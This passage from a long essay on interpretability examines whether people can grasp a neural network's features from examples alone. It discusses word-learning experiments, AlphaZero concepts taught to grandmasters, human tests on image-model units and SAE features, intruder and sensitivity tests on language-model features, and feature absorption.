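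Adults and children didn't entirely share a similarity space. Given three different animals as examples, adults included 87% of the other animals in the concept, and children only 62%. Xu and Tenenbaum think the children may have had somewhat different categories, or less stable ones. If an adult and a four-year-old can generalize differently from the same three examples, we should expect a person and a network to differ more, at least for features that match no familiar category.

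The participants may also have learned less from the examples than it seems. They could have translated "fep" into "Dalmatian" or "dog" and then used the English word to sort the pictures. Xu and Tenenbaum consider this unlikely for the children, because many four-year-olds don't know the word "animal" and some of the narrow groups, such as yellow trucks, have no name of their own. But the students knew all the relevant words, so their results don't show whether adults learn as quickly from examples of something they have no word for, which is the case that matters most for replacing labels with examples.

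### Examples side by side

In 2011, Spencer and colleagues argued that people narrow a word's meaning in this way only if they see the examples at the same time. A child might see one Dalmatian today and another next month, so the effect may have little to do with how children learn words outside a laboratory. Lewis and Frank (2018) replied with *Still Suspicious*, 12 studies that varied the details that differed between the earlier experiments. They reproduced both sets of results and concluded that the order of the trials mattered and the timing of the examples did not.

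The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's study always completed the trials with one example before those with three. Someone who has just seen one Dalmatian introduced as a "fep" may think there is a reason the next word comes with three examples. The order of trials can't explain the children's results, because each child saw either one example throughout or three throughout.

*Word learning as category formation* (2025) explains the effect without assuming that learners reason about chance. In its model, a learner who sees several objects together compares them and gives more weight to the properties that recur when she forms her idea of the category. For example, spots may get little weight when she sees one Dalmatian, but much more when she sees three together. For examples that people see together, this model makes the same predictions as Xu and Tenenbaum's theory.

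A feature's exemplars normally appear together on one screen, so both theories predict that five texts about watermelon will give the reader a narrow idea of the feature. Their predictions may differ once she learns that a program picked the texts that activate the feature most strongly. She should reconsider if she narrowed the meaning because she took the texts for a random sample, but not if she narrowed it because "watermelon" recurred and so stood out. Fernbach's mixed results on random sampling are consistent with both explanations.

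### Concepts from a chess program

Unlike the experiments above, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used concepts that came from a machine, AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. The researchers had no names for the concepts, so they used examples to try to teach them to four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

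AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is likely to win, and the search uses this output to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the network's internal state that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another. They call each direction a concept vector. It is a feature in the sense used so far, because its dot product with the state gives a number for every position.

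To find a vector **v**, they took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and one that it rejected, and compared the network's states **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ after the same number of moves t. They then looked for the solution to

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every t

The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, and keeping it small makes most entries zero. In practice, the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected ones, which makes a vector less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

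The researchers first tried the method on concepts that chess players already have. Vectors for the presence of particular pieces met the condition on 99% of new cases in one layer of the network, and vectors for strategic themes did so on 92%. Vectors for the quantities that Stockfish, another chess engine, uses to judge a position met it on only 76%. So the quality of the match varied even for concepts with known answers.

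Schut and colleagues filtered the new vectors with two tests before showing any to grandmasters. The first tested whether each vector was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it. Before training, this student had to choose the same move as AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of those positions, and after training it had to do better on new ones. Only 2.4% of the vectors passed. The second test kept vectors that could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

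The second test was meant to check that the concepts were new to people, but it did so by comparing human games with AlphaZero's, which is only indirect evidence about what a grandmaster knows. The first test has a different weakness. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same kind of network and training, so the two had far more in common than AlphaZero and a human player. The researchers could also adjust the student's weights directly, whereas a grandmaster has to work out the concept from the examples. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be easy to teach to an AI system and hard to teach to people.

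### Three phases and four grandmasters

The examples took the form of puzzles. Each puzzle was a position that fitted a concept vector, and its solution was the move AlphaZero chose. The study had three phases:

1. The player suggested a move for each of a set of puzzles.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

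Each player had three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles if we count those in the second phase again. The concepts mostly differed between players so that the study could cover more of them.

Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages. The numbers of correct answers in this table follow from those percentages and the number of puzzles:

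| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 points |

All four players improved, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. If each puzzle were an independent trial, luck alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. The uncertainty is greater than that, because the puzzles came in groups of four about the same concept and only four people attempted them.

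### What else could have raised the scores

The players can't have improved by remembering the answers, because the puzzles in the last phase were new. A dozen puzzles are also unlikely to have made four of the world's best players much better at chess in general. But the design doesn't rule out several other explanations.

The new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues say difficulty and quality may have varied from puzzle to puzzle. They could have checked for this by giving two of the players the two sets in the opposite order, but they don't describe doing so. With only four puzzles per concept, one or two easy ones would noticeably change the results.

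The grandmasters may also have benefited from practice with this unusual kind of task. Schut and colleagues could have measured that effect with a control group that studied, for example, AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts, but they describe no such group. They did make this comparison for the AI student, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when trained on positions chosen for a concept.

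The most serious possibility is that the players learned AlphaZero's general style. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so any knowledge of the program's habits would help. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces, switches readily between the two sides of the board, and does not avoid slow wins. A grandmaster who had just compared his own moves with a dozen of AlphaZero's could easily notice some of this. The first player, who had got every puzzle wrong, also had good reason to distrust his first idea the next time.

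The AI student's results provide some evidence for this. Training on a concept's positions also made the student agree with AlphaZero more often in random positions, though the gain was smaller than for the concept itself. If the student learned something general along with the concept, the grandmasters may have too. One could check by teaching a player one concept and testing them on another. Any improvement on the second concept would have to come from style, practice or easier puzzles.

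Even if the improvement was entirely due to the concepts, it would not show that a player's concept applied to the same positions as the vector. The players saw only positions that fitted a concept and had to find a move. They never had to say which positions the concept applied to. AlphaZero's choice of move also depends on the rest of its network and on its search, so someone could understand a concept perfectly and miss the move, or find the move for another reason.

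In one of the new puzzles, for example, a grandmaster correctly moved a Black bishop to c6, which stopped White from advancing a pawn and made the bishop and a rook more active. A player who had learned "stop the opponent's plan first" could have found this move, and so could one who had learned "improve your worst piece". One correct answer can't show which of these concepts the player had, or whether either was the one in the network. Finding out would require positions where the two concepts lead to different moves, and near misses where AlphaZero's concept doesn't apply.

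The study is good evidence that top chess players can get something useful from a machine's examples, though it isn't clear what. It is weaker evidence that people can learn a network's features in general this way. Schut and colleagues kept only the small share of vectors that another AI could learn, and they showed examples of these to people who had spent years learning which chess positions resemble each other. Most readers of exemplar sets have no comparable training in what a language model represents.

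### What the players wrote

The players also wrote down their thoughts at each stage. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. The scores may therefore understate what the players noticed. However, strong players consider several moves in any position, so mentioning AlphaZero's move doesn't show that they understood it.

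In other cases, the comments suggest that a player found the right move without fully understanding the plan behind it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first phase, but after seeing the continuation he wrote that a later queen move "didn't occur to me". In a later puzzle for the same concept, he rejected AlphaZero's move, and Schut and colleagues conclude that he probably hadn't learned the concept.

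The comments also show that the players were learning from more than examples. AlphaZero's continuations often included a reply to the move a player had preferred, so he could see what was wrong with it. One grandmaster had developed a bishop to a natural square, whereas AlphaZero first used it to provoke a pawn move. After comparing the lines, he could explain in ordinary chess language that the provoked pawn weakened Black's plan and gave White something to attack.

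He was explaining only one position, though. In the published comments, the players rarely say what the puzzles for a concept have in common. Schut and colleagues try to do this themselves for one concept, which they describe as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's, and exploiting tactical weaknesses. They also found that its vector was related to vectors for space and for recapturing pieces. Their description would fit many good chess plans. The concept may have no short name, or the vector may combine several ideas that do, and the players' comments aren't enough to tell which.

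Some comments support the suspicion that the lesson was about AlphaZero's style. The grandmaster who missed the queen move summed up the program's plan by writing that "White is not in a hurry". The remark is perceptive about this position, but Schut and colleagues say much the same about AlphaZero's play in general, and attribute its lack of hurry to training that never rewarded the program for winning quickly.

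## Tests with people on image models

The grandmasters had to find a move, but they weren't asked which positions a concept applied to. Researchers studying image models ask people something closer to that. They show people examples for one unit of a network and ask which of two new images activates it more. The network's activations determine the right answer, so a participant gets no credit for a sensible idea that doesn't match them.

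### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports tests with people on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that was then several years old. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image. In this study, a unit is one of these detectors, and its activation on an image is its average response across all positions.

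In the main version of the task, a participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant has to pick which of two new photographs, shown between the two sets, activates the unit strongly. The other activates it hardly at all or negatively. Guessing is right half the time. The participant learns the correct answer after each choice, but the next trial is about a different unit, so the feedback mostly teaches people how to do the task.

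The reference images were either natural photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, or synthetic images. To make a synthetic image, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes it to raise the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, explain the appeal of synthetic images with the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most will probably show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. A synthetic image is supposed to contain only what activates the unit.

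Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by how well they worked. Ten people who knew about such networks did the task for 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing.

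Because guessing alone gives 50%, these percentages make the participants look better informed than they were. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses, and knows it in a share k of trials, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

so 92% correct means that participants knew the answer 84% of the time, and 82% means 64%.

Wittgenstein thought people could take even a slip of pure green in several ways, so he would not have been surprised that the synthetic images, though purer samples, failed to settle the matter. Several participants found that some of these images matched no concept they could understand. But the test also favoured photographs. Feathers usually come with a bird in the new images too, so someone who wrongly thinks the unit is for birds will still choose correctly unless an image shows feathers without a bird, such as a feather boa. The 92% score therefore shows that people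 can predict a unit's response to typical photographs, but not that they have identified the right aspect. Borowski and colleagues defend the design by arguing that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, which is reasonable as long as the inputs stay typical.

### More examples, and examples of the opposite

In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of whom had no background in the subject, did the task for 80 units with different numbers of reference images. With a single strong image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine strong and nine weak images, they were right 91% of the time for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one and adding weak images each tended to help. The experts did no better than the others, so the task doesn't seem to need extensive training.

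Participants told Borowski and colleagues that if one of the two new photographs clearly resembled the weak images, they chose the other. This strategy works even for someone who doesn't know what the strong images have in common.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people can answer correctly by elimination alone. It kept the weak reference images but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. People should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time on units from ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. In one trial shown in the paper, the weak images make it clear that the unit isn't a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the strong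 images show.

People can validly use negative examples to rule out answers, but the images that activate a unit least are usually nothing like the near misses a good teacher would choose. For example, knowing that corn doesn't activate a unit doesn't help anyone work out whether a feather without a bird does.

Elimination also helps people more with some networks than with others, which distorts comparisons. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet-50 slightly easier for people than ViT-B/32, with 83% correct against 80%. But accuracy without informative strong images was about 23 points lower for ResNet-50 and about 27 points lower for ViT-B/32, so those images helped people more with ViT-B/32.

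The units that people found easy mostly responded to clear object parts or shapes. The hard ones had varied reference images, or responded to something very small, such as eyes, that also appeared among the weak images. For one unit, only four of ten people chose correctly with photographs, but nine did with synthetic images, so purer examples can occasionally help. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants found the right image, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it. The participants may have learned something from the examples that they couldn't put into words, but they could also have guessed luckily or ruled out the other image.

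### Away from the strongest images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine image models. They collected over 130,000 responses from online workers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers used them.

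These results are for the easiest possible pairs. The strong reference images came from the 180 photographs that activated the unit most, out of about 1.28 million, and the strong test image came from the next 20. All the strong images were therefore in the top 0.02%.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test images less extreme for two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it that had learned from captioned images. The reference images stayed at the extremes. The table shows how far down the ranking the strong test image moved, with rough numbers for a collection of 1.28 million:

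| Difficulty | Position of the strong test image | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the reference images | 180 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Yet accuracy with natural references fell drastically at this first step, and it kept falling as the test images became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test that condition further. Nearly all units became harder to understand, and the units people had understood best in the easy version did not reliably remain the best understood.

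The invented food feature, whose strongest inputs are all about watermelon, suggests how this can happen. In the easy version, the strong test image is another watermelon. In a harder version, the participant might have to choose between a bowl of soup and a parked car. The soup activates the feature more, but someone who has seen only watermelons has little reason to choose it. People learned from the examples what the feature responds to most strongly, but much less about how it responds to everything else.

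Part of the drop may instead have come from participants finding it harder to rule out the wrong answer, because the harder pairs also used less extreme weak images. Colin and colleagues measured elimination only on the original, easy kind of pair, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the drop this explains.

### Was the harder test fair?

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether their task was unreasonable. If a unit responded very strongly to a small group of cat pictures and moderately to cars, reference images of cats would give people no chance with a test image of a car. To check for this, they plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. Each plot had a single hump that tapered off smoothly towards the strongest activations. They concluded that the less extreme test images probably show the same behaviour as the reference images.

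This is weak evidence. GoogLeNet wasn't one of the two models in the harder test, and a plot of activations shows how many images reach each level but not what is in them. Suppose a unit's activations average 3 on cats and 2 on cars, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The plot would show one smooth hump, but about 87% of the images with an activation above 4 would be cats. A very small group of unusual images could also go unnoticed, since 180 photographs are 0.014% of the collection. In Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, the mix of inputs does change with the strength of activation.

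If the strongest images differ in kind from the rest, the test was unfair to the participants, but those images would still be an incomplete definition of the feature. A reader who saw only cats would not know that the feature also responds to cars. The drop therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to define a feature by its strongest examples, whatever the check finds.

The choice to test single units matters more. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the network represents each feature in one unit. They argue that the approach can't be entirely misguided, since people did better than chance, but accept that this doesn't rule out other ways of encoding features. Many units are polysemantic, so the drop in the harder test might be smaller for SAE features, if each of these really responds to one thing. The two models in that test are also old, so the size of the drop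 may not carry over to current ones.

### SAE features in newer image models

Researchers often interpret the SAE features of image models by examining the images that activate them most strongly themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach. They also tried similar images, such as Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag, and the feature stayed inactive. In DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, they found a feature that also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian images would have misunderstood it. Stevens and colleagues avoided this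 mistake by looking at more images, but they relied on their own judgment, so the example doesn't show how well other people would predict when either feature would activate.

Colin and colleagues tested this with people. They trained SAEs on six models and examined about 6,000 features. Two of the models were trained on labelled photographs. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and used for many tasks. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers took the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of it. For a given feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heat maps showing where it was active. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. In a separate experiment, people described features in their own words. The analysis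 covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

This task avoids the problem of elimination, because there is no wrong photograph to rule out. To score a click, the researchers compared the activation at that point with the rest of the photograph. If p is the share of points at or below the clicked one, and p₀ is the corresponding share for a point of average activation, then a click above the average scores

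s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. If 70% of points are below the average and the click beats 94% of points, the score is 0.9. The table gives the typical scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Training | Click score | Click score with a second kind of heat map | Average confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) |
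|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86 | 74 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80 | 69 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 80 | 72 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 80 | 72 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71 | 58 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 65 | 3.68 |

So people can often generalize from examples of an SAE feature to a photograph that wasn't chosen to activate it maximally. This is more encouraging than the earlier results with single units, although the tasks differ too much to compare the numbers. The scores also depend on the method used to estimate where a feature is active. A second method lowered every score by 6 to 14 points and moved the smaller ViT from second place to fourth, but the larger ViT stayed ahead of all four foundation models.

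DINOv2 had the lowest click score, and different people's descriptions of its features agreed least, yet people were more confident about its features than about any other model's. This supports Paulo and Belrose's later decision to leave intuition out of their definition of an interpretable feature, since people can feel sure they understand a feature from a set of examples when they have misread it.

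Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that might explain why people understood some models' features better than others. People did better with models whose features were active in small regions, and with models that matched human judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Matching human judgments of finer similarity, such as how alike two butterflies are, made no clear difference, and a model's accuracy at classifying images did not predict how well people did. The result on broad similarity is what we would expect from Quine's account of learning from examples. But with only six models, any of several correlated properties could be responsible.

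The clicking task has a large gap, though, because participants only had to say where a feature was active, not whether it was active at all. Someone could find the right spot in every photograph they were shown and still be unable to recognize photographs that don't activate the feature.

In a small survey reported in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), sixteen people looked at examples for two SAE features and described what each feature responded to. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly the parts of new photographs would activate each feature. Most people gave the expected descriptions, "branches" and "water", but found the predictions much harder. The correlation between their predictions and the real activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely from person to person.

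Google's language model Gemma did better, with 0.66 and 0.88, although it saw only written captions of the image parts. It first wrote a description from examples, then made predictions from that description. For the water feature, a few words were enough for fairly accurate predictions. The comparison somewhat favors Gemma, because scoring many small parts of photographs takes patience as well as understanding. It also covers only two features, both with common names, so it can't show how labels and examples compare for features without common names.

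Six of the 20 test photographs did not activate the feature anywhere. Seven of the 16 people correctly identified all or nearly all of these six, while the language model identified four. Those seven people had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Working out a precise description may have helped them see what does not activate the feature, or they may have looked at the examples more carefully.

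## Tests on language-model features: examples without labels

In the clicking task, people never had to judge whether a feature was active at all. Researchers who study language models have tested this more directly, in two ways that don't use labels. They asked judges to pick out the text that doesn't activate a feature, and they had a model write new texts that should activate it.

### Picking the odd one out

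Paulo and Belrose adapted their intruder test from research on topic models, which are programs that group words by topic. In that research, people had to find the word that didn't belong in a list. Paulo and Belrose tried their test on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. For each question, a program divided the texts that activate a feature into ten groups (deciles) by how strongly they activate it, drew four texts from one group, and added an intruder, a text that activates some other feature but not this one.

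The judges picked the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest deciles. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If we correct for lucky guesses, as with the image tests, the judges knew the answer 56% of the time overall and 73% of the time for the strongest deciles.

People were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features. For one in seven features they were right less than 30% of the time, so the examples gave them almost no information.

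Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores for the 56 features correlated with the human scores at 0.85. People did better than the model on most features. Paulo and Belrose see this as a good sign, because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Researchers could therefore use a model to compare many more features than people have time for, but it has to be a capable model, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

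Paulo and Belrose tried a small embedding model as a simpler judge, but it did badly. Most results were close to 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and even the strongest decile reached only 0.64 to 0.70. They suspect the model couldn't make use of the brackets. If so, the pattern was in the examples, but this model's similarity space was the wrong one for finding it.

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose, who knew what SAE features tend to look like. They answered 10 to 20 questions about most features, so they could have learned from earlier questions about the same feature, though they shuffled the questions to limit this. The language model had no such advantage because it started afresh on each question. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that they were consistent but doesn't show how other people would do. Experts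 did no better than novices in Borowski and colleagues' image task, so experience may matter little here too.

### Why the intruder is easy to find

Suppose a reader has to pick the odd one out from four of the watermelon snippets and "the council voted to raise parking fees". They will pick the parking fees whether they think the feature is for the word "watermelon", fruit, food or summer scenes. All these interpretations get full marks, although at most one is right.

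Most real intruders are like this one. They come from texts that activate other features, and the program doesn't choose them for their resemblance to the examples. A high score therefore shows that a judge can see something that a feature's activating texts share and unrelated texts lack, but not that the judge knows where the feature's boundary lies. Testing that would require a near miss as the intruder, such as a text about pears or lipstick. Methods that add near misses to the examples supply such texts.

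A judge may also identify the intruder from its randomly placed brackets, for example when four texts have brackets around a noun and one has them around "of the". Paulo and Belrose matched the number of highlighted tokens, but that doesn't make the random positions look meaningful.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that people can decide whether a text should activate a feature by looking at other activating texts, without an explicit description. For unrelated texts, this holds for most of the features they tested. But the test shows only that nobody has to write a label down. The judges may still have silently put the pattern into words, just as Xu and Tenenbaum's students could have translated "fep" into "dog".

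Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a judge can't tell a feature's activating texts from unrelated ones, those examples can't define the feature for that judge, though other examples might.

### Strong and weak activations

Accuracy fell as the activations became weaker, but it stayed above chance even in the weakest decile. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest. For the features that judges understood best, it was above 75% in every decile.

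This looks much better than the drop Zimmermann and colleagues found for image models, but they asked people to use strong examples to judge weaker ones, and the intruder test doesn't. Its four activating texts all come from the same decile, so a judge can compare weak activations with each other, which someone who sees only a feature's five strongest texts cannot do.

Paulo and Belrose ran another version that does compare strong and weak activations. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength, and the judge has to find it. If features were either on or off and each had a single meaning, texts from different deciles would look alike, and judges would be right about 20% of the time. If features instead measured the degree of something, one strongly activating text among four weak ones should be as easy to find as one weakly activating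 text among four strong ones.

The results fit neither description. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest text from among four of the strongest. When most of the texts were weak, it essentially never did better than chance, and when the odd one out was strong, it was right only about 13% of the time. Perhaps strong examples resemble each other closely, so a weak one stands out, while weak examples vary so much that a strong one looks like the most typical of the five. The model would then avoid picking the strong one, which would explain why it did worse than chance.

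For someone who defines a feature by its strongest texts, the 51% is the most important result. It means a language model could often distinguish the texts at the top of the ranking from those at the bottom, so the strongest texts give an incomplete picture of many of these features.

### Writing new texts from the examples

Wittgenstein tests how a learner has interpreted a definition by looking at what she goes on to do. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give a language model this kind of test. The model sees a feature's examples and writes new texts like them, and the researchers check whether these texts activate the feature.

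For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 examples. Ten were the strongest, and a weighted draw that favoured stronger activations supplied the other five. They cut each one down to the activating token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read these snippets without any description of the feature and wrote ten new texts. Its instructions were to keep whatever the examples had in common, to vary only what they varied, and to mark the tokens that should activate the feature. A feature's sensitivity is then

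sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (new texts written)

Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with watermelon. Their examples mention a craving during pregnancy and a Densuke watermelon that costs $600, and the new texts include a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition.

They applied it to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 met their conditions for inclusion, and most of these had high sensitivity. They looked especially at the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a label predicted each feature's activations very well. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (just under 2%) on at most a fifth.

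GPT-4.1-mini might have misunderstood the examples for those features. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with a feature's examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature "indistinguishable". All 16 texts written for a different feature got one of the two lowest ratings, "weakly related" or "unrelated", so the judges weren't approving every text.

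The sample is small, and at least one of the researchers helped with the rating. Still, the two percentages are close enough to suggest that people couldn't tell which of these texts would activate the feature. In such cases, a feature with a high interpretability score fails Paulo and Belrose's own test of interpretability, which is whether a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones. The usual scoring methods don't detect this failure because they rarely use non-activating texts that look so much like activating ones.

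### What sensitivity doesn't measure

A writer can reach a sensitivity of 100% without understanding the feature. For example, the strongest texts for the invented food feature are all about watermelon. A writer who sees only those will write ten more texts about watermelon, and all ten will activate the feature, even though the writer doesn't know that soup would too. Writers are likely to do this because they are instructed not to introduce new kinds of variation. In Feldhus and Kopf's terms, the test measures the purity of the writer's idea but not its coverage, so it can reveal an idea that is too broad but not one that is too narrow.

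The inclusion criteria also excluded many features that might have done worse. A feature had to activate on at least 15 texts in the 2 million tokens, which ruled out rare features. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its own snippets after Tian and colleagues shortened them. This second condition removed 51% of the features in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in SAEs with a million.

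Those numbers are a problem for exemplar sets in general. The main advantage of examples over labels was that each example actually activated the feature. For many features, the original text activated the feature, but the snippet on the screen would not if someone ran it through the network by itself, because the program has cut off something the feature depends on. A longer snippet would often fix this, but it would also give the reader more irrelevant material to consider.

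Across 112 SAEs from another collection, excluding these features, about 36% of the total, raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Tian and colleagues had good reason to exclude them, since nobody can tell whether a new text of the same length fails because it lacks the right property or because it is too short. But the remaining features are probably simpler than average.

The test may also understate some features' sensitivity. The new texts failed to activate a feature more often when the token that should have activated it came near the beginning. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues think early placement may explain the zero for three of them.

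### Misleading examples or a defective feature

One possible explanation for a feature being inactive on texts indistinguishable from its examples is that the examples are misleading. The feature may follow a rule that a person could understand but that is narrower than the examples suggest, and a better selection would reveal it. For instance, a feature might respond to watermelon only as an ingredient, but its 15 examples might happen not to make this clear.

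Or perhaps the feature is defective, responding to some texts about watermelon and not to others for no reason a person would find meaningful. More examples wouldn't help the reader then, because there is nothing more to understand. Tian and colleagues favour this explanation. They point out that an SAE's features are learned approximations, unlike neurons, which are part of the model itself, so it makes sense to ask how good the features are.

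Calling a feature defective assumes that it should follow some concept, but a feature can apply to a definite set of inputs without following one. It still matters to someone choosing examples whether the problem is a bad selection or arbitrary gaps in the feature, because they can fix only the selection.

Feature absorption is a known cause of such gaps, and it fits neither explanation neatly. *A is for Absorption* introduced the term for cases where a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. As an SAE gets larger, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra, geometry and so on. The mathematics feature can then stop activating on some of these topics, even though they are all mathematics.

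A small example shows why training encourages this. Suppose a model represents all mathematical texts with a direction **m** and adds a direction **a** when the text is about algebra. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. An SAE could use one feature for each direction:

**m** + **a** = 1 · **m** + 1 · **a**

The total activation is 2. Alternatively, the algebra feature could have a direction that already includes mathematics:

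**m** + **a** = √2 · [(**m** + **a**)/√2]

This gives exactly the same state with a total activation of about 1.41. Since training penalises total activation, it favours the second solution, in which the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra. The SAE's formula can produce this. With the weights **m** − **a**, the mathematics feature has an activation of 1 for a text about geometry and 1 − 1 = 0 for one about algebra.

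The resulting feature has a clear rule, "mathematics except algebra", but hardly anyone would guess it from activating examples alone. A reader who sees fifteen snippets about triangles, fractions and calculus will probably conclude that the feature responds to mathematics, without noticing that algebra is missing. Even a reader who noticed might attribute it to chance. More activating examples would make the gap easier to notice but could never prove that the feature excludes algebra. A single algebra text marked as inactive would be much stronger evidence.

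The workshop version, *A Is for Absorption*, tests SAE features that seem to detect a token's first letter. The first letter of every token in the vocabulary is known, so nobody has to judge resemblance. Some features still fail to activate on tokens where they apparently should. This rules out one doubt about Tian and colleagues' results, that people might see a resemblance that isn't there.

*Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* describes artificial cases in which the experimenters controlled how often the underlying features occurred together. Absorption appeared when the features co-occurred, and could appear even when one didn't always accompany the other, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. When the strength of the co-occurring features varied, the general feature was sometimes weakly active and sometimes inactive. Where it is weakly active, the gap in its extension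 depends on the threshold, so an algebra text might belong to the mathematics feature's extension at a threshold of zero but not at a slightly higher one.

Absorption would also explain why larger SAEs did worse in Tian and colleagues' tests. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often the features were active. A larger dictionary has more features that are "specific in unintuitive ways", as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, and these can activate in place of general ones.

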